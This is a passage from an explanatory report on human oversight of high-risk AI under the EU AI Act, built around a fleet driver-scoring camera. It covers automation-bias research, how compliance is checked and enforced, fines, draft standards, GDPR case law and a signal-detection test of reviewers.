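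*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms that tested job applicants. Managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often tended to hire worse workers. The overrides may not have caused the worse hires, because managers may have overridden the test more when they had fewer good applicants. But the finding is a reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of good oversight.

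### The better the system, the harder it is to stay alert

Overseers also seem to make less effort when they expect the system to be right. Kaya and Bogers summarise an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who worked with AI of different quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI. With better AI, they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

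Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. Trained professionals can therefore be misled even with the scan in front of them.

The figure doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians worse overall. In a hypothetical case, AI assistance might cut their errors from 100 to 44, with 20 of the remaining errors caused by trusting the AI. Automation bias would account for 45.5% of the remaining errors, even though the AI had cut total errors by more than half. To judge the AI's overall effect, a hospital would also need to know how many errors the clinicians made without it.

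These findings suggest that a warning at the start of the job will not be enough to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because the temptation to stop checking grows with each correct output. Improving the detector could therefore make the reviewer less careful just as the remaining errors become harder to find.

### Drivers and the steering-wheel check

A driver who supervises partial automation has the same problem, but often has only seconds to act. Early systems required the driver to keep both hands on the wheel and checked this by measuring turning force. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) explains that evidence then emerged of drivers getting around the check and driving hands-free. This was one reason carmakers moved to cameras that track the driver's attention.

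The steering-wheel check failed because it measured a usual sign of attention rather than attention itself. Once drivers knew what the car measured, they could produce that sign while doing something else. This evidence does not show how common the behaviour was or how much attention improved with cameras. But it is useful because it concerns what drivers did with real products, whereas participants in a simulator, with a researcher watching, have little reason to cheat.

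A fleet reviewer could satisfy a similar check without watching the footage. If the scoring tool requires every clip to play to the end before she can accept a flag, she can read her email while it plays. Skipping the footage is harder if she has to record what the driver was doing, although she could still type "phone" each time.

Research on aircraft and other automated systems suggests why supervision is difficult. Wilson and colleagues cite 1990s research on "out-of-the-loop" performance, which found that people lose track of a situation when information goes to the machine instead of to them. They also describe "management by consent", which keeps pilots involved, and therefore somewhat aware, by requiring their agreement. Like the approval gate described earlier, this helps only if the person still judges each case.

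The problem is greater in automated vehicles, which let the driver stop watching the road. Deans and colleagues give the example of a driver who has ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. A driver who has been watching a film can pass the car's checks that they are in the seat, awake and responsive without knowing that a lorry is merging ahead.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* ranks three ways in which oversight can work by how demanding they are. The least demanding is "handover", which means taking over from a failing system. Next is detecting errors, and the most demanding is relying on the system only when it is right. Even handover requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely, so a working control for intervening in or stopping a system is of little use to someone who must first work out what is happening.

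There is less evidence on retrofitted fleet cameras. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that driver monitoring had improved greatly in the previous two to three years but was still hard to make work for all drivers. They also said that the industry had not agreed on how to test retrofitted systems and that suitable standards were unlikely within the next few years. Some vendors review the data to confirm alerts before they reach the fleet manager. Without a common test, a haulier cannot easily compare how many false alarms two products produce or how well each vendor's reviewers remove them.

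### Explanations and warnings

Explanations have had disappointing results, though they are the most obvious remedy because Article 14(4) expects overseers to interpret the output with the tools available. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In the published example, the generic AI put two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female". Even with this clear an indication of bias, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

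Both AI groups received explanations, so the experiment did not measure the effect of explanations separately. The professionals might have followed the generic AI even more often without explanations, but the explanations were not enough to prevent discrimination.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article, reports a similar result from another experiment. People did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. Hauliers who expect reviewers to learn the camera's weaknesses on the job may find that they learn little if nobody tells them which of their decisions were wrong.

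Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. Explanations also seem more valuable when the task is difficult. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. It recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see a prediction without reasons, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence.

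The last of these distinctions matters for the scoring tool. A message such as "flagged because of head angle" explains why the software flagged the driver but gives the reviewer no way to tell whether it was right. A clip is the more promising aid because it shows her what the driver did, although neither experiment tested anything like it.

Warnings did no better than explanations. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it ensured they would not. If such messages worked well, the first group should have followed its AI less often, but it did not. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's concern that a notice about automation bias alone would achieve little.

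### Training and confidence displays

Wilson, Sim and colleagues also tested something similar to the bias training that many employers use. Half the conditions began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. People who took the test before screening CVs tended to make choices that were about 13% less in line with racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

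The researchers conclude that such training could help stop AI bias from spreading to people's decisions, but their results support this only weakly. The order of the tasks changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs, but the study did not show that the order made them follow the AI less. The apparent benefit was also uneven, and for low-status jobs it came partly from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates. Training that makes a reviewer think about her own prejudices may be worthwhile, but she also needs to learn how the camera fails.

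In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals were somewhat more likely to choose an applicant when the AI gave a larger difference in grades, so they responded to the strength of a recommendation. This hints at how people might respond to confidence displays, but a grade is not a probability of being right, and the biased AI could give a strong grade for a bad reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, which is a weaker claim than saying that it works.

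### Judging first, and having enough time

Asking the reviewer to judge before she sees the software's label is meant to keep the label from influencing her. In the Jobindex data, however, recruiters who looked at the AI's list before running their own searches then searched in a way that was fairer to women than recruiters who skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommendations had a beneficial influence.

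This result does not refute the case for judging first. The recruiters chose when to use the list, and a fairer search may not be more accurate. Searching for new candidates also differs from deciding whether a flag is correct, where the reviewer has only two answers and the label suggests one of them. A vendor could settle the question for its own product by running a trial like the hypothetical one with 24 fleet managers described earlier.

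The evidence on time is also indirect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave everyone four minutes per scenario, about a minute for each qualified CV, to imitate the pressure of real screening. Since nobody had longer, the study cannot show whether more time would have helped. At Jobindex, recruiters spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this could explain why the ratios varied from month to month, but they did not isolate its effect.

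Review time can still matter, since a reviewer with 12 seconds per clip cannot watch most clips properly, whatever her training. But these studies do not establish that two minutes is the right limit or that doubling it would halve her errors. A vendor that puts such a figure in its instructions needs evidence from its own users.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The researchers did not test either. Both seem practical for a scoring tool, because a second reviewer can recheck a sample of clips and explain any disagreement. Feedback seems harder to provide in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

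### False assurance

Some researchers conclude from results like these that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Green argued that they shared an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, most research suggested that people could not reliably perform any of the functions these policies gave them.

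Green argued that such policies let agencies avoid accountability and create a "false sense of security" about adopting flawed algorithms. People could feel this false security even if oversight worked fairly well, as long as they overestimated how well it worked.

His review predates the final AI Act, but more recent experiments have led others to similar conclusions. Members of the University of Washington team argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short, because people cannot adequately identify and reduce the AI bias that enters their decisions. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

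Others argue that these studies tested oversight under poor conditions. The opinion article in The Parliament Magazine accepts that people are often poor supervisors, but it also describes child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice and people in autonomous cars who intervened when danger arose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise treats the effectiveness of oversight as dependent on people's skills, the technology and the organisation around them. It distinguishes checking individual outputs in real time from examining results over days or weeks, which different people may do.

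This distinction explains much of the disagreement. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. The two hiring experiments also tested that kind of oversight, and their results support his doubts that it protects against bias. Article 14 is broader because it also covers stopping the system and monitoring its operation, and monitoring can reveal a bias that no single clip shows.

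The evidence that such monitoring works is weaker, however. The Jobindex recruiters improved individual shortlists, but nobody asked them to look for patterns. They also had expertise, responsibility and independent access to information, which a small haulier may not be able to provide. Their results don't show that a system becomes fairer whenever a person can reject its outputs.

Green would let government agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but only if an agency first justifies using the algorithm at all, shows evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and obtains public approval. Public approval makes less sense for a private haulier, but the demand for evidence fits well. Before using scores for warnings, the haulier could repeat the vendor's test with known errors on its own reviewer, giving her only as much time as she has in a normal week.

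## Who checks compliance, and with what powers?

The vendor of a fleet scoring tool doesn't have to show anyone the results of such a test before it sells the tool. For most systems on the use-case route, outside checks begin only after sale. By contrast, built-in driver monitoring has to pass an authority's tests before the carmaker can sell the first car.

### The vendor checks itself before sale

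Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Annex VI, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the vendor to do the following:

- verify that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, complies with Article 17
- examine the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, including Article 14
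- verify that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation

The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility" and registers the tool in an EU database. It must also upload the instructions for use, so an authority can read them without having to request them.

The vendor therefore assesses its own oversight measures. If it has never watched a fleet manager use the tool, it may conclude in good faith that a reject button satisfies Article 14. Annex VI doesn't require anyone outside the design team to take part, although a careful vendor would involve someone.

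Under Article 43(6), the Commission can use a delegated act to extend assessment by notified bodies to these areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will have little evidence of how well self-assessment works until authorities have examined some self-assessed systems.

### When a notified body takes part

Providers of biometric systems (area 1 of Annex III) can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists in December 2027, all these providers will need a notified body. The vendor of a cab camera that detects a driver's rage would need one too, assuming the safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition at work allows the camera.

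The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, so it sees the instructions, the test results and the provider's reasons for choosing each oversight measure. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. For the rage detector, it could ask for a test on clips with known errors.

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system. The body audits the provider periodically and visits the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, but not the customers' depots. It can therefore find out whether a reviewer is able to catch false alarms, but not whether a haulier gives her enough time to do so.

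A manufacturer of a product under Section A of Annex I follows the procedure in the law for that product, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. A notified body examining an insulin pump would also check how a nurse can override the pump's AI. Under the Omnibus, these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

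### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use it to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements, including human oversight. A vendor that records only crashes and lost connections would learn nothing about human oversight. A better plan would track how often each haulier's reviewers reject flags and how long they take, and would specify what result makes the vendor step in.

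The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the vendor needs it before sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which leaves vendors three months before the duties begin. Lawmakers originally wanted a binding template by February 2026.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. It must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. For a death, suspicion is enough. The Act also sets final deadlines:

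| Incident | Deadline after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The deadline can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a haulier that waits a week to tell the vendor may use up half of the vendor's reporting time. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

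A breach of fundamental rights rules counts even if the system causes it only "indirectly". Suppose the camera repeatedly flags a driver with an eye condition, the reviewer upholds the flags and the haulier dismisses him. If the dismissal breaches EU rules on disability discrimination, the vendor probably has to report it, even though people made both decisions. The Commission's guidance on reporting should help with cases like this. It was due by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft for consultation that September.

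After reporting, the vendor must investigate and correct the problem. Before it has told the authorities, it must not alter the tool in a way that could hide the cause, for example by releasing a new version of the detector. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### What a market surveillance authority can demand

The market surveillance authority is the first independent examiner that can see how people oversee the scoring tool in practice. Article 74 applies the EU's general market surveillance rules to everyone with duties under the Act, including deployers. An authority can therefore inspect a depot and ask for the logs and the staff rota. If the logs show 12 seconds per clip, the authority has evidence that neither the vendor's documentation nor a laboratory test could provide.

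The authority can obtain full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and if tests and audits based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient. This limit should seldom hinder an inquiry into oversight, because an inspector can usually test whether a stop button works, or whether deleting a flag restores a bonus, without reading the code.

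Authorities have a harder time knowing where to look for breaches. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as an essential contribution to enforcement. Article 87 also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A reviewer who tells the authority that she has too little time would have some protection against retaliation, which Article 26 does not give her.

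Some tools will have two supervisors. Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive competence over most providers that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. If a large AI company sold a driver-scoring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company, but a national authority would supervise the haulier. If that authority found that the tool produced too many false flags for reviewers to keep up with, it could ask the AI Office to act against the company. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it will.

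### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 gives further powers to public bodies that enforce EU fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies, when a case involves an Annex III system. Since the Omnibus, they obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

If the documents don't show whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body that receives a complaint from a driver who wears tinted glasses could have the camera tested on drivers with and without such glasses. But the article refers to testing the system "through technical means", which may not cover testing the reviewers. To show that reviewers approve errors, the equality body might have to rely on the logs.

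### From a finding to a recall

Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can include disabling systems that customers already use. The operator must act within 15 working days, or sooner if sectoral law sets a shorter limit.

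In that time, a vendor could correct a misleading accuracy figure or release an update that hides the software's label until the reviewer has recorded her own view. It would be unlikely to finish retraining and retesting its detector, so it would probably have to suspend scoring.

If the operator doesn't act, the authority must itself restrict or ban the tool on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must also take appropriate measures. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

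Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. This could be useful for oversight, because lawyers disagree about whether Article 14 requires oversight to succeed. Suppose a vendor's design passes every test, but reviewers at most hauliers still approve false flags. The authority could order changes because of the risk to drivers without having to find that the vendor had breached Article 14, but it could not then fine the vendor for a breach of that article.

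Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly use the filter to treat an Annex III system as not high-risk. Any provider using the filter must register the system and summarise its reasons in the EU database, which gives authorities a starting point for checks. The authority can order the provider to comply, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

The vendor of a scoring tool would more likely claim that its product serves only safety and so falls outside Annex III altogether. Article 80 doesn't cover that claim, and the vendor would not register the tool. An authority could proceed under Article 79, but only after learning from a driver or a competitor that the tool exists.

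### Fines

Article 99 penalises breaches of Articles 13 and 14 indirectly, through Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. A provider that omits an override or supplies misleading instructions can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26.

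For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. The table shows the result for four invented companies:

| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Haulier with 50 drivers | €8 million | €240,000 |
| Medium-sized vendor | €40 million | €1.2 million |
| Small mid-cap vendor | €150 million | €4.5 million |
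| Large vendor | €2 billion | €60 million |

The haulier's maximum fine is less than the cost of two years of proper oversight. In the earlier example, checking every flag for 50 drivers took 96 hours a week, which costs about €125,000 a year at €25 an hour. A haulier that expects an inspection once a decade would save money by skipping the checks. An order to stop using the tool may deter it more than a fine, especially if it has built its bonus scheme around the scores.

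When setting a fine, authorities must consider, among other things, how many people were affected, whether the company was negligent, what safeguards it had and whether it reported the problem itself. A vendor that had tested its interface on real reviewers should therefore fare better than one that had not, even if the test missed something. Giving an authority false or misleading information, such as edited review times, has a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the same rule for smaller companies applies.

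Article 99(4) does not list the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 or the right to an explanation in Article 86, so penalties for breaching them depend on national law. Each member state also decides how far it can fine public bodies. A city bus company that neglects oversight might therefore be fined in one country but not in another.

### The separate chain for built-in monitoring

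Because of Article 2(2), none of these powers applies to a carmaker's drowsiness or distraction warning. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 provides other ones.

The approval authority decides on approval after the technical service's tests. It must also check "conformity of production", meaning that the carmaker has procedures to ensure that each car matches the approved type. It repeats these checks during production and can test samples from the factory.

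Market surveillance authorities then test vehicles already on the market. Each year, a country must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with 400,000 new registrations need run only ten. The tests can cover anything from emissions to brakes, so years may pass before anyone tests a drowsiness warning.

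If a vehicle breaks the rules or presents a serious risk, authorities can stop its sale or require the carmaker to fix or recall it. The Commission can also test vehicles itself, order measures across the EU and fine the carmaker up to €30,000 per vehicle. For 10,000 cars with a faulty warning, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than the AI Act's maximum for most vendors.

An alarm that the driver can mute therefore undergoes outside testing before sale, but a score that could get the driver fired does not. After sale, however, the AI Act lets authorities learn more about how people use the scoring system. A vehicle inspector can check that the alarm sounds, but can't find out from the car how drivers usually respond to it, because the alarm system must delete its data immediately.

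### How ready are the national authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and the notifying authorities that designate and supervise notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026.

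The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries with both kinds of authority on 17 June 2026. Another 12 had made partial progress and six had appointed none. By November, 16 countries had still not finished appointing authorities, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's account of a Politico report. The Commission confirmed that six of them had no authority and ten had only provisional decisions.

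The last two counts conflict in places. Hungary is among the six countries without an authority in the November report, but the Future of Life Institute lists a 2025 government decree that appointed one. Despite this, it is clear that most countries had not finished more than a year after the deadline.

In Estonia, the responsible minister said that the decisions needed to end the delay could come at the start of the next parliament's term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She would prefer a central EU authority. In September 2026, Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* reported a similar call from experts. The Act requires the Commission to consider whether an EU agency is needed in a report due by August 2029. In the meantime, the Commission can open infringement procedures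 against member states that miss the deadline, as a German member of the European Parliament has asked it to do.

All 27 countries had named their fundamental rights bodies by June 2026, but these bodies now depend on their country's market surveillance authority for documents and tests. Austria had 19 rights bodies on the Commission's list but no market surveillance authority. If it still has none in December 2027, an Austrian equality body will have nobody to ask for documents or tests.

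A named authority may also lack inspectors. The Act requires authorities to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, and the Commission must report on national authorities' resources by 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for scoring tools begin. Specialists are scarce at the Commission too. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its unit for evaluating the most advanced AI models had 36 staff in July 2026, and that unit is not responsible for scoring cameras.

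Countries have also organised supervision differently. Cyprus gave the work to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies. A single authority can concentrate its technical experts. But whether a reviewer has enough time and independence depends partly on working conditions, which a labour inspector who knows the workplace may judge better than a telecoms regulator.

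No authority can have found a provider in breach of Article 14 yet, because the article does not apply until 2 December 2027. The enforcement powers have formally applied since 2 August 2026, so an authority could already act against a cab camera that unlawfully infers drivers' moods. The first decision on human oversight will probably come well after December 2027. Older systems are largely exempt, so an authority will first have to find a newer one.

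## How can an authority tell whether oversight works?

The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it sets no numerical threshold for effectiveness. The vehicle rules give an approval authority a pass mark for drowsiness warnings, but an inspector who visits a haulage company has no pass mark for the person reviewing the camera's output. If the reviewer catches 70% of the camera's mistakes, the inspector cannot tell from Article 14 or Article 26 whether that is enough.

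*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if an organisation justifies it only afterwards. The Commission could narrow this gap in its guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, but it had not issued them when it published its draft on classification in May 2026. An examiner therefore has to assemble criteria from research, non-binding guidance, draft standards and data protection rulings.

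### Deliberate errors and 32 documents

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has written a guide to Article 14 as well as one on transparency. The Article 14 guide (AESIA, 2025) goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and proposes measures for providers and deployers. It isn't binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as standards and Commission guidelines appear.

AESIA's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system. In this mode, the system is set up to produce some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. AESIA wants deployers to use this mode before the system goes live and for training.

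AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real error. This restriction makes sense for an insulin pump, but a reviewer who knows she is being tested will probably pay more attention than she would on an ordinary working day.

For high-risk systems, AESIA's guide usually recommends a human "in the loop", who approves the system's action beforehand, rather than "on the loop", who steps in only afterwards. Article 14 doesn't require prior approval, so an inspector could not treat its absence as a breach in itself. Under either arrangement, AESIA wants the system to record both what it proposed or did and what the person finally did. With both records, an inspector can at least count how often the person disagreed with the system.

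AESIA pays less attention to results. Of the 32 documents it lists for the technical file, the provider is responsible for 20, the deployer for 11 and both for one. Most are requirements documents, manuals and descriptions of governance. The only one on forced errors is a manual explaining how the mode works, and none records how many errors the staff caught. A haulier could complete its share of the file without finding out whether its reviewer can recognise a mirror check. AESIA does recommend assessing people after training, so an inspector should ask for those results along with the manuals.

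### What the European Data Protection Supervisor would audit

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on how people behave. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves decisions and is more than a formality. "Effective" oversight tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS does not offer these definitions as an interpretation of the law, but an examiner can use the second to measure oversight by its results.

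The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover:

- how far operators rely on the system uncritically
- whether they would do better to judge a case before seeing the system's output
- whether the interface gives them enough time and information
- whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge the system

An inspector could easily overlook the last of these. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Testing only the software would have shown that the override worked, but not that some managers restricted its use.

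In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated welfare debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. At the haulage company, an inspector should therefore ask for any performance targets the reviewer has, and talk to her without her manager present.

The EDPS also discusses checking only a sample of decisions. This saves time, but errors outside the sample go uncorrected, and the check comes after the decision has taken effect. The EDPS recommends representative samples and closer scrutiny of cases with high risk or low confidence. For the scoring tool, a random sample might include few drivers in tinted glasses, so an inspector should select extra clips of them.

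The EDPS cites Threat Image Projection, a technique from airport-style X-ray screening, as a way to keep people alert. The software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught them. AESIA advises keeping deliberate errors out of live use, but the technique is compatible with that advice if a planted item can't have consequences. A vendor could put staged clips into the reviewer's normal queue, as long as the software removes them before calculating anyone's score.

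### Standards that may arrive late

Harmonised standards could give authorities firmer criteria for judging whether oversight works. A system that meets those standards is presumed to conform, but an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence, and a provider can choose another way to comply.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its sister organisation CENELEC originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1, but have since split it. Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now covers only logging. Part 3 covers transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute.

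Part 1 has been at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft, since 28 May 2026, and CEN lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. Part 3's progress is harder to tell. In March 2026 the Serbian institute approved a project to adopt it, but that is a step in Serbia's procedure and is weak evidence of how far the European text has got. Even if Part 3 were published at the same time as Part 1, vendors of scoring tools would have only about six months before their duties began, and the presumption would not apply until the Commission had published the reference.

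The logging draft may help an examiner less than its subject suggests. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. An authority should be able to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could allow this without recording whether the reviewer watched the clips. The draft has a clause on the people who review matches in remote biometric identification and another on events that help deployers monitor a system, but its definition of traceability concerns how the system functions.

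A separate draft standard, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), could matter more for measuring oversight. It would require providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, and to monitor throughout the system's life whether their controls work. Human oversight is one of these controls, so a provider might have to commit to a figure that an authority could hold it to, for example that at most one in ten of the flags a reviewer upholds will be wrong.

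However, the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so a vendor could choose a high one. The vendor would have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an inspector would have reason to ask why it tolerates four wrong flags in ten when a competitor tolerates one. The drafts are also not yet consistent with each other, since prEN 18228 still refers to Part 1 by its old title, which includes transparency and human oversight.

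### Real and symbolic intervention in data protection law

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, courts and data protection authorities have already had to determine when a person's role in a decision is real. The article restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, so an organisation can fall outside it by having a person decide.

In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who signs whatever the system proposes does not meet this test.

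The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its staff had. In 2021, a lower court had accepted Uber's argument that its staff had investigated the cases, after hearing that two members of a specialist team had to agree on a deactivation. In a parallel case, the appeal court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used automated decisions, including those involving "fraud probability scores".

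In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the recipient "draws strongly" on that score to grant or refuse a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court considered the score's actual influence on the outcome, not which organisation formally made the final decision.

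The Dutch data protection authority gave practical advice on such considerations in draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, published for consultation in March 2025. The guidance covers the people involved, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. Among other things, the authority warns that time pressure or a confusing system can affect the outcome even when a person formally decides.

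An inspector can apply much of this at the haulage company by asking for the reviewer's qualifications, checking whether she sees the driver's explanation as well as the clip, and counting how often managers depart from the scores. The Uber ruling also suggests that a company should have to prove what it says about the human role, and that a rule requiring two people to agree is not proof by itself.

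A court applying Article 22 of the GDPR needs to know whether a person really took part in the decision. Under the AI Act, the person must also be able to reduce the system's risks. If the reviewer's role is symbolic, the haulier has very probably breached Article 26(2) of the AI Act. If she studies each clip carefully but still mistakes most mirror checks for phone use, the oversight doesn't work, even though she really takes part in the decision.

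### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Researchers have tried to define what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these to the reviewer:

| Condition | What it means | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can influence the system in ways that matter for her task | Have her reject a flag, then check whether the lost bonus returns |
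| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the system, its state, her options and their consequences | Ask her to explain several flags and what would happen if she rejected them |
| Self-control | She can act autonomously and stay attentive | Look at her shifts, interruptions and the number of clips waiting |
| Fitting intentions | Her aims suit the role | Look for quotas or appraisals that reward upholding flags |

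The first two conditions correspond closely to the abilities in Article 14(4), and the vendor can build much of them into the product. The other two depend more on the haulier. Article 14 does not mention the overseer's intentions, although Robodebt shows how much harm can follow when an organisation rewards the wrong ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

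Sterz and colleagues say that how much power and knowledge a reviewer needs varies with the context. The four conditions are useful for identifying why oversight cannot work, for instance because the reviewer lacks permission to delete a flag, but they don't give an authority a way to measure success. Two reviewers could appear to satisfy all four and still differ greatly in how many mirror checks they recognise.

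### A test with 200 known answers

To measure that difference, an examiner can use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions made on imperfect evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight. The reviewer's task is to pick out the wrong flags from among the right ones. The theory separates how well she can tell them apart, called sensitivity, from how readily she rejects a flag when in doubt, called response bias. (This "sensitivity" describes the reviewer, not the detector.)

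Suppose an authority prepares 200 flagged clips with known answers. As in the camera's normal output, 31% of the flags are right, so 62 are right and 138 are wrong. The reviewer gets two minutes per clip, as the vendor's instructions recommend, and does the test over several days because it takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Her invented results are as follows:

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
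|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 97 | 12 | 109 |
| Reviewer upholds | 41 | 50 | 91 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

She upholds 91 flags, of which 50 are right, so the share of correct flags rises from 31% to 55%. She rejected 70.3% of the wrong flags and 19.4% of the right ones. Signal detection theory combines these two rates in a measure called *d′*:

$$d' = z(0.703) - z(0.194) \approx 1.40$$

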